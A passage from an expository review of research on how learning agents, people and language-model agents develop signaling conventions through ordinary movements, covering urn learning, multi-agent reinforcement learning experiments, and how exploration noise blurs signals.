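Adding a third state, signal and act allows an imperfect arrangement called *partial pooling*. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and it uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1 and picks act 3 after signal 2 or 3. The agents then win two thirds of the time. State 3 has a spare signal that could be used to distinguish states 1 and 2, but neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

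Argiento and colleagues saw partial pooling in simulations but left open whether it was permanent. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that urn learning can converge to it. In *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, Skyrms (2014) reports simulations by Jeffrey Barrett, who ran the process a thousand times for a million rounds each. Partial pooling occurred in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

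Unequal probabilities can prevent a signaling convention from forming even with two states. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the signals and always picks the act for that state succeeds in 90% of the rounds. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues sometimes ended this way. Similarly, if robots in the corridor turn off through a side door in only one encounter out of ten, others may learn to act as though they always go straight on. A sidestep used to signal a turn would then remain useless, however little effort it took.

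### Learning rules that avoid the trap

Skyrms compares urn learning with a rule called *probe and adjust*. An agent following this rule nearly always repeats what it last did in the same situation, but occasionally tries a random alternative. It keeps the alternative if the payoff is higher than before, goes back if it is lower, and flips a coin if the two are equal. A probe need not be cheap, but the agent must always be able to return to its earlier action. The rule derives from a more complicated one that Kimbrough and Murphy used in 2009 to study tacit collusion among producers.

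Agents that follow this rule learn to signal perfectly with any number of states, whatever the states' probabilities, as long as they have enough signals. In the smallest game, the sender and receiver each have four possible habits, which makes 16 combinations. Two of these are perfect codes. Any change to a perfect code lowers the payoff, so the agent that made the change reverses it. Eight other combinations are one probe away from a perfect code, and the remaining six are two probes away. Agents that keep probing therefore eventually reach a perfect code and stay there. Partial pooling cannot trap them, because they accept some changes that bring no immediate gain.

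The guarantee depends on favourable conditions. Skyrms assumes that only one agent probes at a time, although a variant in which agents stop probing after a success doesn't need this assumption. Probe and adjust also works poorly when payoffs vary by chance. If one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 50%, an agent using probe and adjust will play the better one only 70% of the time, because it judges each machine by a single result. An agent using urn learning will eventually play the better machine almost always. In the corridor, the time two robots take to pass each other may depend on many things besides the latest sidestep, so a robot could drop a useful signal after one bad encounter.

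*Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) keeps the urns but gives the sender one for each signal, filled with balls that represent states. The sender goes through the urns in a fixed order, drawing one ball from each, until a ball matches the current state. It then uses that urn's signal. If no ball matches, it does nothing. The receiver goes through its possible acts in the same way, with an urn of signals for each act. After a win, each agent adds a matching ball to the urn that produced its choice.

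This arrangement makes the states compete for each signal. In the ordinary urn model, the urns for states 1 and 2 can both fill up with signal A, because nothing that happens in one urn affects the other. In Shearer's model, every ball for state 1 in the urn for signal A makes the sender less likely to use A in state 2. A state also leaves later signals free once it has acquired an early one. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of balls for the current state in the urns for the first two signals, the sender uses the second signal with probability

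x₂ × (1 − x₁)

As x₁ approaches 1, this probability approaches zero, and the second signal remains available for another state.

Shearer proves that whenever this process settles into fixed habits, those habits form a perfect code, for any number of states and any probabilities. The published proof covers the two-state case in full and extends the same argument to larger games. In simulations with five states, one of which occurred only 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of runs had a success rate above 99.9% after ten million rounds. Two robots that met a hundred times a day would need about 270 years to play that many rounds.

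### Recognising a movement as a signal

The urn models don't explain how a receiver learns which of its partner's actions to treat as signals. Their receiver starts with an urn for each signal, so it only has to learn what each one means. A robot in a corridor sees its partner drift, pause, turn and sidestep, and nothing marks the sidestep as worth responding to.

Quinn's wheeled robots, whose rocking began as collision avoidance, show that evolution can solve this problem. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, identify Quinn's work as the only earlier study to address it directly. But they point out that the robots' system was innate and *iconic*, meaning the signal resembled what it stood for. They wanted to know whether people could develop learned, arbitrary signals using only their movements.

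In the Embodied Communication Game, each of two players controls a stick figure in a box of four coloured squares. Both players see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish the round on squares of the same colour. The computer picks new colours for every round and ensures that the boxes have at least one colour in common. The pair's final score is their longest run of consecutive points, so occasional lucky matches don't produce a high score.

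Only a player's final square affects the score, so a player can circle the box or move back and forth and lose only a few seconds. These movements are therefore cheap reversible actions. The players' interests also coincide, so they have no reason to suspect a bluff. Even so, only seven of the twelve pairs managed to communicate in about 40 minutes of play, although all the participants were fluent speakers of a language. The longest runs of these seven pairs ranged from 14 to 83 points, while the other five pairs never got beyond 7.

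Five of the seven successful pairs took the same route, though not all of them completed it. They first settled on a default colour, usually red, and went straight to it whenever they could. They scored better than chance this way without communicating. Eventually one player had no red square and did something unexpected, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box. In interviews, players said they had meant something like "No red!" Their partners responded by choosing another colour even when they had red themselves. After enough rounds, both players settled on the same second colour, say blue, and the movement came to mean "blue". They then easily agreed on movements for the other two colours. In the remaining two pairs, one player invented a complete system and used it until the other worked it out.

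To find out how much the default colour mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran the game with twelve new pairs and changed one rule. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round. All the systems that the earlier pairs had developed would still have worked, but choosing the same colour every time was no longer a good strategy. Only two of the twelve pairs succeeded.

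Across both versions, 17 pairs included someone who made repetitive movements that looked like an attempt to signal. Six of these pairs had already established a default colour, and in all six the partner caught on. The partner caught on in only three of the other eleven. Similar movements worked much more often when the partner had a firm expectation that they could violate. This comparison could be confounded, because pairs that established a default may also have been more attentive in general.

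In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) compared a simulation of how communication evolves with experiments on people. They concluded that humans are an important exception to the general pattern because they can show that they intend to communicate, which probably no other animal can do. A player who circles the box for no apparent reason counts on the partner to wonder why. A Q-learning robot cannot discover a signal this way because it does not consider why its partner acts.

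But a convention based on a default colour may not require any such insight. Two simple learners could settle on red because it is rewarded immediately, just as the agents in the urn models settle on their first successful pairings. A learner without a red square then has to go somewhere else, and its movement indicates that red is unavailable, whether or not the learner intends it to. The movement is a cue, and if the other learner's response to it earns them both a point, ordinary reinforcement can turn it into a signal. In the corridor, a sidestep would be easiest to notice once the robots had learned to keep to a steady course otherwise.

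## Artificial teams that signal through ordinary moves

Agents can most easily turn a movement into a signal when they share one reward, because none of them gains by bluffing. Between 2017 and 2024, several research groups trained such teams in simulated worlds and games. In 2026, researchers put agents built on large language models in similar situations.

### Pointing, guiding and pushing

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained agents in a two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a particular landmark. The agents developed a simple language from abstract symbols they could utter, and their average reward in training was −0.33. Agents that could neither speak nor see one another averaged −0.92, because they all headed for the middle of the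 landmarks.

Mordatch and Abbeel then removed the symbols and varied what the agents could perceive. When agents could see where others were looking, the first agent pointed at a landmark by gazing at it, and the second went there. When they could see only positions, the first agent led the second by walking to the landmark, although it got no direct reward for going there. When the second agent could see and hear nothing, the first pushed it to the landmark. Pushing is coercion in Smit's sense, since it works whether or not the second agent responds.

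An agent can shift its gaze back at once, while walking takes time that the agent might need for its own goal. The agents that could use either method pointed with their gaze, which took less time. However, Mordatch and Abbeel described these behaviours without measuring how often they arose or how well they worked.

The agents also had help that most learners lack, because the training algorithm could calculate, through the simulator, how a small change in one agent's behaviour would alter the other's movement and the team's reward.

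In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) gave a similar task to agents that learned by trial and error. The task, Silent Guide, has three landmarks, and only the Guide knows which one the Listener should reach. Both agents lose points in proportion to the Listener's distance from it. The Guide's own position doesn't affect the score, so it can walk anywhere and back without penalty. Even so, when the agents learned from this reward alone, the Listener came to ignore the Guide and settled in the middle of the landmarks.

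Tian and colleagues solved the problem by paying the Guide to be informative. Its total reward was

r = rₑ + α × r꜀

where rₑ is the reward from the task, r꜀ is a communication reward and α sets the balance between them. To calculate r꜀, the Guide used a neural network that estimated the goal from an agent's movements. The reward was the improvement in this estimate over the best earlier one. Suppose an observer at first gives each landmark a probability of 1/3, and a step by the Guide raises the correct one to 2/3. The step then earns log₂ 2, or one bit. Because the comparison is with the best earlier estimate, the Guide can't earn the reward repeatedly by misleading the observer and then correcting the mistake.

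With this reward, the Guide walked to the landmark and the Listener followed. A move that carried no penalty and could be fully reversed therefore became a signal only after the designers rewarded its effect on an observer. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents learned to guide without a reward for guiding, probably because of their training method. But the comparison is imperfect, because Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded agents for predicting one another's goals in their more complex environments.

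### Chasing a faster evader

Unlike in Silent Guide, where only one agent had anything to convey, every agent's movements in a pursuit may matter to all the others. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* describes three pursuers chasing an evader across a surface whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the left reappears on the right. Each pursuer learns independently, sees everyone's position and chooses a new heading at each step. A capture earns 50 points, and every step without one loses 0.1. Since pursuers can turn instantly, they lose little by making a small detour and can easily reverse it. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it towards the widest gap between pursuers.

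Slow pursuers that start learning from scratch almost never catch the evader, so they have few successes to learn from. To help them, the researchers made the pursuers 20% faster than the evader at first and gradually slowed them down. In the first phase, they also had the pursuers run straight at the evader to gather experience of successful chases. Neither aid was enough by itself.

With both, the team could catch the evader while moving at half the evader's speed. Three comparison teams failed once their speed fell to 80% of the evader's. One ran straight at the evader, one followed a hand-written encircling strategy, and one was trained the same way as the successful team, but its members could not see each other. The third comparison is the most informative because the two teams differed only in what they could see. The pursuers that couldn't see each other learned rigid roles and always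 closed in from the same angles. Those that could had looser roles and adjusted to their teammates' movements, sometimes moving away from the evader to keep the formation intact.

The researchers measured how much information passed between pursuers by calculating the mutual information between one pursuer's heading and a teammate's heading at the next step. This is zero if the headings are independent, and one bit if a pursuer's choice between two equally likely headings always determines its teammate's next heading. The successful team averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, while the comparison teams averaged at most 0.15. The successful team's average rose as the pursuers became slower.

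But at low speeds, the measure also rose slightly for the pursuers that ignored each other and ran straight at the evader. The chase had temporarily drawn them into a triangle that looked like teamwork. Some of the 0.375 bits may have arisen the same way, since all the pursuers were reacting to one evader. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) later used a more direct test, by altering an agent's internal estimates about its teammates and checking whether performance fell.

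Even if the pursuers were responding to one another, they may not have been signaling. A pursuer blocks part of the evader's escape wherever it stands, so its position is useful even if its teammates don't respond. If teammates simply adjust to it, the position is only a cue. The experiment did not test whether pursuers chose positions to influence their teammates.

### Bids and offers

In bridge, partners convey information through moves that they cannot take back. Each player sees only 13 cards. Before play begins, they take turns bidding for a contract, which is a number of tricks they commit to winning with a certain trump suit or with none. Every bid other than a pass gives information about the bidder's hand, but it must be higher than the last bid, so it also rules out all the lower contracts.

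Tian and colleagues trained a pair to bid while the opponents always passed. The players earned the score of their final contract plus the communication reward. They developed a clear code. Tian and colleagues measured the strength of hands in the usual way, with 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. A player that opened with one spade had an average of 4.5 points in spades and just over 2 in each of the other suits. After this bid, the partner estimated that the player had 4.6 points in spades. Players opened with a pass when their hands were weak, averaging about 5 points in total instead of 11. A pair trained without the communication reward improved faster at first but later fell behind.

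The designers also had to discourage passing. If both players open with a pass, the deal ends. When such deals had no consequences in training, players tended to pass unless they were very confident in their hands. Tian and colleagues therefore deducted the best score the pair could have achieved with those cards. Penalizing passes in this way can encourage an agent to explore much as a lower penalty for bidding would, although the penalty for bidding itself did not change.

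In a negotiation, by contrast, an agent can replace an offer until someone accepts it. In *Emergent Communication Through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents negotiated how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents took turns either proposing a division or accepting the other's latest proposal, and they earned nothing if time ran out before they agreed.

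In some pairs, called cooperative, both agents received the sum of their rewards. These pairs did best if each item went to whoever valued it more, so the agents had to find out each other's values. In one version they could see only each other's offers. In another they could instead exchange strings of symbols that had no preset meaning and carried no penalty, and in a third they could not communicate. The table shows the average share of the maximum joint reward that cooperative pairs achieved.

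| What the agents could see | Random limit of 4 to 10 turns | Always 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Symbols | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Seeing offers did not help when the time limit was random, but it seemed to help when the agents always had ten turns. Cao and colleagues suggest that the agents were slowly learning to use their offers as a code for their values. They may have needed the extra turns because making an offer that nobody accepts loses nothing while there is plenty of time, whereas under a random limit, each exchange after the first few turns risks losing everything. The pairs took about three turns on average under the random limit and about nine when they were sure of having ten.

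However, the evidence for a code is thin. Pairs that saw offers gained only 0.03 from the longer limit, and most of the difference arose because the pairs that saw nothing did worse. At least three quarters of these pairs' results were 0.90 or better, so a minority of very poor results must have pulled the average down to 0.85. Cao and colleagues showed that the symbols contained information about the agents' values but did not run the same test on the offers.

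Self-interested agents, which each kept their own reward, mostly repeated a single symbol. Under the random limit, they achieved 0.75 of the maximum joint reward with symbols, 0.77 with no communication, and 0.87 with both symbols and offers. An offer binds the agent making it if the other accepts, so a rival has a reason to pay attention to it. Offers also have an obvious meaning from the start, so commitment may not be the only reason they worked better.

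### How much cheap moves can carry

In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what a team can achieve when its members already know which moves are signals. Their Implicit Channel Protocol uses *scouting actions*, which mainly affect what agents can observe. These actions either don't affect the environment's state or the rewards, or all affect them in the same way.

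Hints in Hanabi qualify as scouting actions because every hint uses up one token. They also show that a scouting action need not be reversible. The definition does require the alternatives to use equal resources, which isn't guaranteed just because each uses few. Since every hint in Hanabi uses the same number of tokens, a player can choose between hints based only on what they convey, without weighing that against the tokens used.

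A scouting action conveys information both by what it reveals and by the agent's choice of it over the others. For example, in Guessing Numbers, each of three agents has a digit that only the other two can see. An agent may guess its own digit once, for 10 points. It can also give up 0.1 points to reveal whether one segment of a teammate's digit is on or off, as on a calculator display. The state of a segment conveys at most one bit. But each agent has 14 hints to choose from, seven for each teammate, so its choice can convey up to log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits to agents that share a code for interpreting it.

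The protocol has four steps:

1. An agent decides whether to take a regular action or send information.
2. If it sends information, a second policy chooses a message from a fixed list.
3. A map that all the agents share converts the message into a scouting action, and the agent takes this action.
4. The other agents see the action and use the map in reverse to recover the message.

The agents learn when to send each message and how to respond, but the designers set which action stands for each message. In one version, the designers pair messages with actions at random before training begins. The training algorithm then adjusts the sender according to how its messages affect the receivers, as it would with a dedicated channel. In the other version, the agents first learn to communicate through a dedicated channel. The designers then replace the channel with scouting actions and continue training.

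For Hanabi, Wang and colleagues added a technique from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. It lets a single move carry a different message to each teammate. Suppose the messages are numbers from 0 to 7, and player A wants to send 3 to B, 6 to C and 7 to D. These add up to 16, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 8, so A takes the action that stands for 0. B can see C's and D's cards, so it can work out that their messages are 6 and 7, which add up to 13. B's message must be 3, the only number from 0 to 7 that brings 13 up to a multiple of 8. C and D work out their messages in the same way.

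In Guessing Numbers, teams using the protocol took 8.63 steps on average, compared with about 12.4 for standard learners. Three of the steps are guesses, so the teams needed about 5.6 hints instead of 9.4. Wang and colleagues also tested a search task in which four agents could see their teammates' goals but not their own. An agent could use a step to reveal a neighbouring square to everyone. Teams using the protocol scored 2.17 times as high as standard learners.

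Hanabi is a demanding test of signaling because the players have too few hints to describe every card. They have to play cards of each colour in ascending order, and a perfect game scores 25. With four players, the protocol averaged 24.91 points in the best of several training runs, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm. The protocol achieved a perfect score in 91% of games, against 41% for the earlier algorithm. A method that searches ahead during play averages 24.96, so both come close to solving the game.

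Changing which hint stood for which message also affected the scores, even though the messages stayed the same. Wang and colleagues shuffled this map in six ways and then retrained the players' other actions. Some shuffled maps worked better than the original, because a hint still reveals real cards whatever it means in the code.

These results show how much a team can convey through low-stakes moves once it has a code, but they don't show that agents would find the code unaided. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to choose suitable moves when there are no obvious scouting actions, which the robots in the corridor would have to solve first.

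### Language-model agents

Agents based on language models already associate words and objects with one another, and these associations might substitute for a supplied code. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the associations are enough for agents to coordinate without messages or practice. They used nine small games and paired some models with copies of themselves and others with different models.

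In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, which doesn't change the score, or remove the wall, which loses 5 points. Alice can also end the game to earn 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess to earn 0.5.

The light is the better option if both players agree on what it means, but it could equally well stand for either animal. If Bob guesses correctly with probability p, the pair earns 20p − 10 points on average. The light therefore beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 75%, and without a shared convention p is 50%.

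Several of the strongest models relied on the light anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned it on no matter which animal they saw, so it conveyed nothing. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used it to mean a cat, which worked when it played with a copy of itself. In one game, however, its partner GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better because they usually removed the wall.

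GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time and turned on the light for both animals in the remaining cases. Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

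Another of the nine games is much like the corridor. Two agents have to swap places through a tunnel that narrows to fit only one of them. They move at the same time and lose 1 point per step until both are through, so an agent that steps forward and backs out loses few points. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each tried to let the other through. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

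The same kind of mistake occurred in a small version of Hanabi when, for example, one player assumed that it should play every card its partner hinted at, but the partner had not assumed that rule. Hayler and colleagues report that in the full game, the strongest language-model agents average about 15 points, even with software that helps them track what they can deduce. Reinforcement-learning methods designed for unfamiliar partners average more than 24.

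Agents did better in Cat & Dog when a short written instruction asked them to avoid any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. They then consistently removed the wall. But discouraging agents from guessing at conventions also discouraged them from forming new ones, so they kept to the safe option even in games where they had time to develop a convention during play.

These models did not train together, so the results show only what they can do at a first meeting. Other work examines agents that choose only once, with no earlier moves to observe. In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model independently choose the same option, and one earns 3 points and the other 2. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would average 1.2. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models on tasks that include settling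 on the same option without communicating. Similar habits can help agents match each other's choices, but they may not help two robots in a single-file corridor, which have to do different things.

### Which experiments varied the cost

Most of these experiments made cheap moves available without testing whether cheapness mattered.

| Task | Cost of an informative move | Can the agent undo it? | Did the cost or reversibility vary? |
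|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing and guiding | Little or nothing for a gaze, time for walking | Yes | No, but the available methods did |
| Silent Guide | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Pursuit | A little time | Yes | No, but the pursuers' speed did |
| Bridge bidding | Loss of lower contracts | No | No |
| Negotiation | Nothing at first, then a risk of running out of time | Until the other agent accepts | Indirectly, through the turn limit |
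| Guessing Numbers | 0.1 points | No | No |
| Hanabi | One hint token | No | No |
| Cat & Dog | Nothing for the light, 5 points for removing the wall | No | Only between the two options |

The negotiation experiment comes closest to testing whether low-risk moves help signaling emerge. The longer limit made early offers safer, and the agents made more of them, but it also changed how the pairs that saw nothing performed. Cat & Dog offered one move with a small penalty and another with a larger one, but the second revealed the animal directly, so the agents needed no convention to interpret it.

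In bridge and Hanabi, artificial teammates have learned to signal through moves they cannot take back. This may be partly because they trained in simulation, where a bad bid or a wasted hint affects only one game. A robot in a real corridor or a shop with real customers cannot start over after a mistake, so being able to undo a move probably matters more there.

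## Why exploration can also prevent signaling

A robot that explores will make the first sidesteps, but it will also pause, turn and reverse for no reason. The argument's second premise is that other agents can tell a probe from noise, and whether they can depends on how much of an agent's behaviour is random.

### How exploration blurs a signal

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer can infer from an epsilon-greedy agent with n possible actions. An observer that knows the agent's exploration rate ε should revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

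P(s | a) ∝ P(s) × [ (1 − ε) × m(s, a) + ε/n ]

Here P(s) is the probability of the hidden state s before the observer sees action a, and m(s, a) is 1 if the agent prefers a in state s and 0 otherwise. The results must then be scaled to add up to 1. Without exploration, the observer can rule out every state in which the agent would have preferred a different action. The term ε/n keeps those states possible, and if ε is 1, the observer learns nothing from the action.

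Suppose there are ten equally likely states and ten actions, and the agent prefers a different action in each state. If it explores 10% of the time by choosing an action uniformly at random, it takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. It would take that same action in each of the other nine states with probability 0.01. After seeing the action, the observer should assign the matching state a probability of 0.91 / (0.91 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.91. With 50% exploration, this probability falls to 0.55 / (0.55 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.55.

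Exploration does more damage when the signal is about something rare. Suppose a robot turns off through a side door in one encounter out of ten. Its only choices before that point are to sidestep or not, and it prefers to sidestep only when it is about to turn. With 10% exploration, it sidesteps in 95% of the encounters where it turns and 5% of the others, so a sidestep raises the probability of a turn from 10% to 68%. With 50% exploration, a sidestep raises it only to 25%. If both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad, the other robot should act on a sidestep only when it makes a turn more likely than not, which happens when exploration is below 20%. Above that, the other robot does better to ignore sidesteps, even though the first robot has learned to prefer them only before a turn.

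An agent can make its signal clearer by repeating it, because random exploration rarely picks the same action twice in a row. In the example with ten states and 50% exploration, seeing the action a second time raises the observer's belief from 0.55 to 0.93. But the agent then has to hold the move for twice as long, which increases its loss if nobody responds.

### Showing teammates the intended action

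A simple remedy is to stop exploring early in training, as some earlier researchers did in Hanabi, but the agents may then miss better strategies. Another earlier method had agents try whole rules for choosing actions instead of single random actions. This kept each action readable but needed much more computation.

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder lets agents keep exploring during training. At each step, an agent carries out an action that may be random. At the next step, the algorithm shows its teammates the action the agent preferred. The teammates can therefore learn what the agent's preferences reveal about its cards, even though some of its actions are random. After training, the agents stop exploring and always carry out the action they prefer, so their teammates no longer need the extra information.

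Hu and Foerster first tried this in a small two-player game in which each player holds one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second sees it before acting. A pair that ignores the cards can always get 8 points, while a pair that communicates perfectly gets 10. Ordinary Q-learners averaged about 9.5 points, and those that could also see their partner's preferred action averaged 9.97.

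The gains in Hanabi were smaller. The table shows averages over 13 training runs for teams that differed only in whether they saw their teammates' preferred actions during training.

| Players | Score without | Score with | Perfect games without | Perfect games with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 45% | 48% |
| 3 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 2% | 7% |

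The method made no difference with three players and helped most with five. The gains may have been modest partly because there was little noise to remove. The agents explored at different rates, but none took random actions more than 10% of the time, and most did so far less often.

The teams also scored lower than hand-written codes in games with three to five players. Hu and Foerster suggest that their method makes a teammate's actions easier to interpret but does not explicitly search for better conventions. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, later reported a new state of the art for two to five players with agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves and search ahead during play.

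### Neither side can start alone

Even if an observer could read every action perfectly, it would have nothing to learn from a partner that had not started signaling. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes this difficulty, which researchers call the *joint exploration problem*. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise the sender learns not to send it again. But the receiver gains from responding only if the sender already signals. If each does its part by chance 5% of the time, both do so together once in 400 attempts on average.

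In some tasks, one action is clearly best for a receiver without information, and a weak pattern in the sender's messages gives it no reason to do anything else. One agent can then keep sending random messages while the other ignores them. In the side-door example, the other robot should respond only if sidesteps are more than nine times as likely before a turn as otherwise. If the first robot has just begun to sidestep twice as often before turning, the other still does best to ignore it, so the first gets no encouragement to continue. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider the objection that this arrangement looks unstable because even a slight pattern should give the receiver something to learn. That is true of Lewis's smallest game with equally likely states, where urn learners always reach a perfect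 code.

Training methods often give agents a small bonus for behaving randomly, to keep them exploring. Bachrach and colleagues point out that this bonus makes the problem worse because it pushes the sender back towards random messages.

They tested two remedies. A bias for *positive signaling* rewards the sender for sending different messages in different situations, and a bias for *positive listening* rewards the receiver for acting differently from how it would act without the messages. Neither bias specifies what the messages should mean.

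In the first task, each agent saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the digits. Without communication, the best possible success rate was 10%. The second task, Treasure Hunt, was set in tunnels. One agent could easily find the treasure but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search a long time to find it. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents did clearly better than agents without communication.

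| Training | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signaling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Bachrach and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain from the symbols as training went on. The speaker's potential gain rose first with the listening bias, and the listener's rose first with the signaling bias. Once a bias led one agent to use the channel, the other could gain by using it too.

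A third remedy, rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, did not help in either task. A speaker can influence a listener with messages unrelated to what it sees. Even with the two successful biases, many pairs in Treasure Hunt settled on a poor code in which the finder reported on only one tunnel. And if the agents' interests conflict, an agent biased toward revealing information or reacting to messages may be easier to exploit.

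Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether a missing listener was the obstacle. Two simulated robot arms had to move an object together, but only one could observe the target, which took one of four values. That arm could send the other one of four symbols at each decision. With a fixed, designer-supplied code, the arms succeeded 94% of the time. When they had to learn a code, they succeeded 56% of the time, not significantly better than the 49% they achieved without messages. But when the learning sender started with a receiver already trained on the fixed code, success rose to 86%.

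This is good evidence that four symbols were enough and that the arms mostly failed to find a code on their own. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the receiver's tendency to respond, because the pair also inherited trained movements and had twice as much total practice.

The problem does not arise in every task either. In another of their tasks, a drone saw which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. The two learned a code and succeeded 98% of the time. One possible explanation is that the arms could often succeed without communicating, so they had less to gain from a partly learned code.

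The codes that emerged were also specific to the agents that had trained together. When Chauhan and Bera paired drones and vehicles from separate training runs, the success rate fell from 98% to 14%. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that Hanabi agents that learn through self-play, including those trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, often fail with unfamiliar partners for the same reason. A robot that joins a new team may therefore face the joint exploration problem again.

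### Finding where a signal works

The agents in these experiments could send a symbol at any time. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) made the task harder by letting messages through only from certain places. In their phone booth maze, the sender and receiver are in separate rooms. The receiver has to choose between two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The sender can hint "up" or "down", but the hint arrives only if both agents are in working phone booths. The correct exit earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 0.5, so a receiver that guesses averages 0.25.

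Sending a hint carries no penalty, yet all five standard methods that Lo and colleagues tried ended up at 0.25. Two of them used information about the whole environment during training, and another rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver. The senders never learned to go to the booth, because going there brought no reward until both agents had a code, and the agents could not develop a code unless the sender went there.

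Lo and colleagues split the problem into two stages. In the first, they added a reward for the mutual information between the sender's action and the receiver's next observation:

R′ = R + β × I(A; O)

R is the reward from the task, I(A; O) is the mutual information, and β sets its weight. Outside the booths, the receiver sees the same thing whatever the sender does, so the mutual information is zero. When both are in working booths and the sender uses the two hints equally often, each hint conveys one bit. This reward led the sender to the booth but gave it no incentive to use the hints there, so Lo and colleagues added a second term that encouraged it to use both equally.

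The first stage was designed to keep the agents from attaching meanings to the hints. In the second stage, the agents developed a code using a technique from Foerster and colleagues, which passes the receiver's errors back to the sender during training and indicates how a different message would have changed the result. The agents then scored well above 0.25. Without either the mutual-information terms or this technique, they went back to guessing.

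The same reward led the sender to prefer a reliable booth to a nearer one that lost half the messages. When the sender instead received a flat bonus for reaching any working booth, it favored the nearer one. However, calculating the mutual information required a simulator that could predict what the receiver would see after each possible action. Robots learning in a real corridor would have to estimate this from experience.

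Having more symbols than a task requires can matter as much as knowing where to use them. In one experiment, pairs of learning agents had to meet without knowing each other's exact location. Two symbols were enough in theory, but agents with two succeeded only 1 to 2% of the time. With three, they succeeded more than 60% of the time and developed three different signaling strategies.

A larger choice of codes probably explains only part of this jump. In a signaling game with two states, 50% of the sender's possible habits distinguish the states when there are two signals, and 67% do when there are three. A spare signal may also help because agents can use it as a neutral default, which makes the other two stand out.

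Spare actions can also become signals when agents have little need to communicate. In *Emergence of Communication and Cooperative Behavior by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sato, Uchibe and Doya trained two agents that earned rewards by entering each other's territory on a straight track. The agents could earn rewards without cooperating, but those with lights and light sensors learned to use them to avoid collisions.

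### When a random move is too brief

A sidestep has to last long enough for the other robot to react, and random exploration may almost never produce one that long. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Latent Telepathy*. In their simulation, a stationary scout saw which of two corridors was blocked and broadcast a compressed version of its camera image. A second robot, the navigator, could not see the blockage and had to choose a corridor.

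The navigator learned to use the message when it moved one grid cell at a time, because a single random step could take it towards either corridor. When it controlled its speed continuously, it failed to learn this, even with a perfectly clear message about which corridor was blocked. It had settled on one corridor, and in 128 test episodes with no message and about the usual amount of noise, it never entered the other.

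The geometry explains why. Each corridor was 1.25 metres to one side of the starting point. The navigator could move sideways by at most 0.05 metres per step and had about 30 steps, so it had to average d = 0.833 of its full sideways speed. Its exploration added independent random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.601 to each step. Over N steps, the noise largely cancels out, and the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√N. The required average was therefore

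z = d × √N / σ = 0.833 × √30 / 0.601 ≈ 7.6

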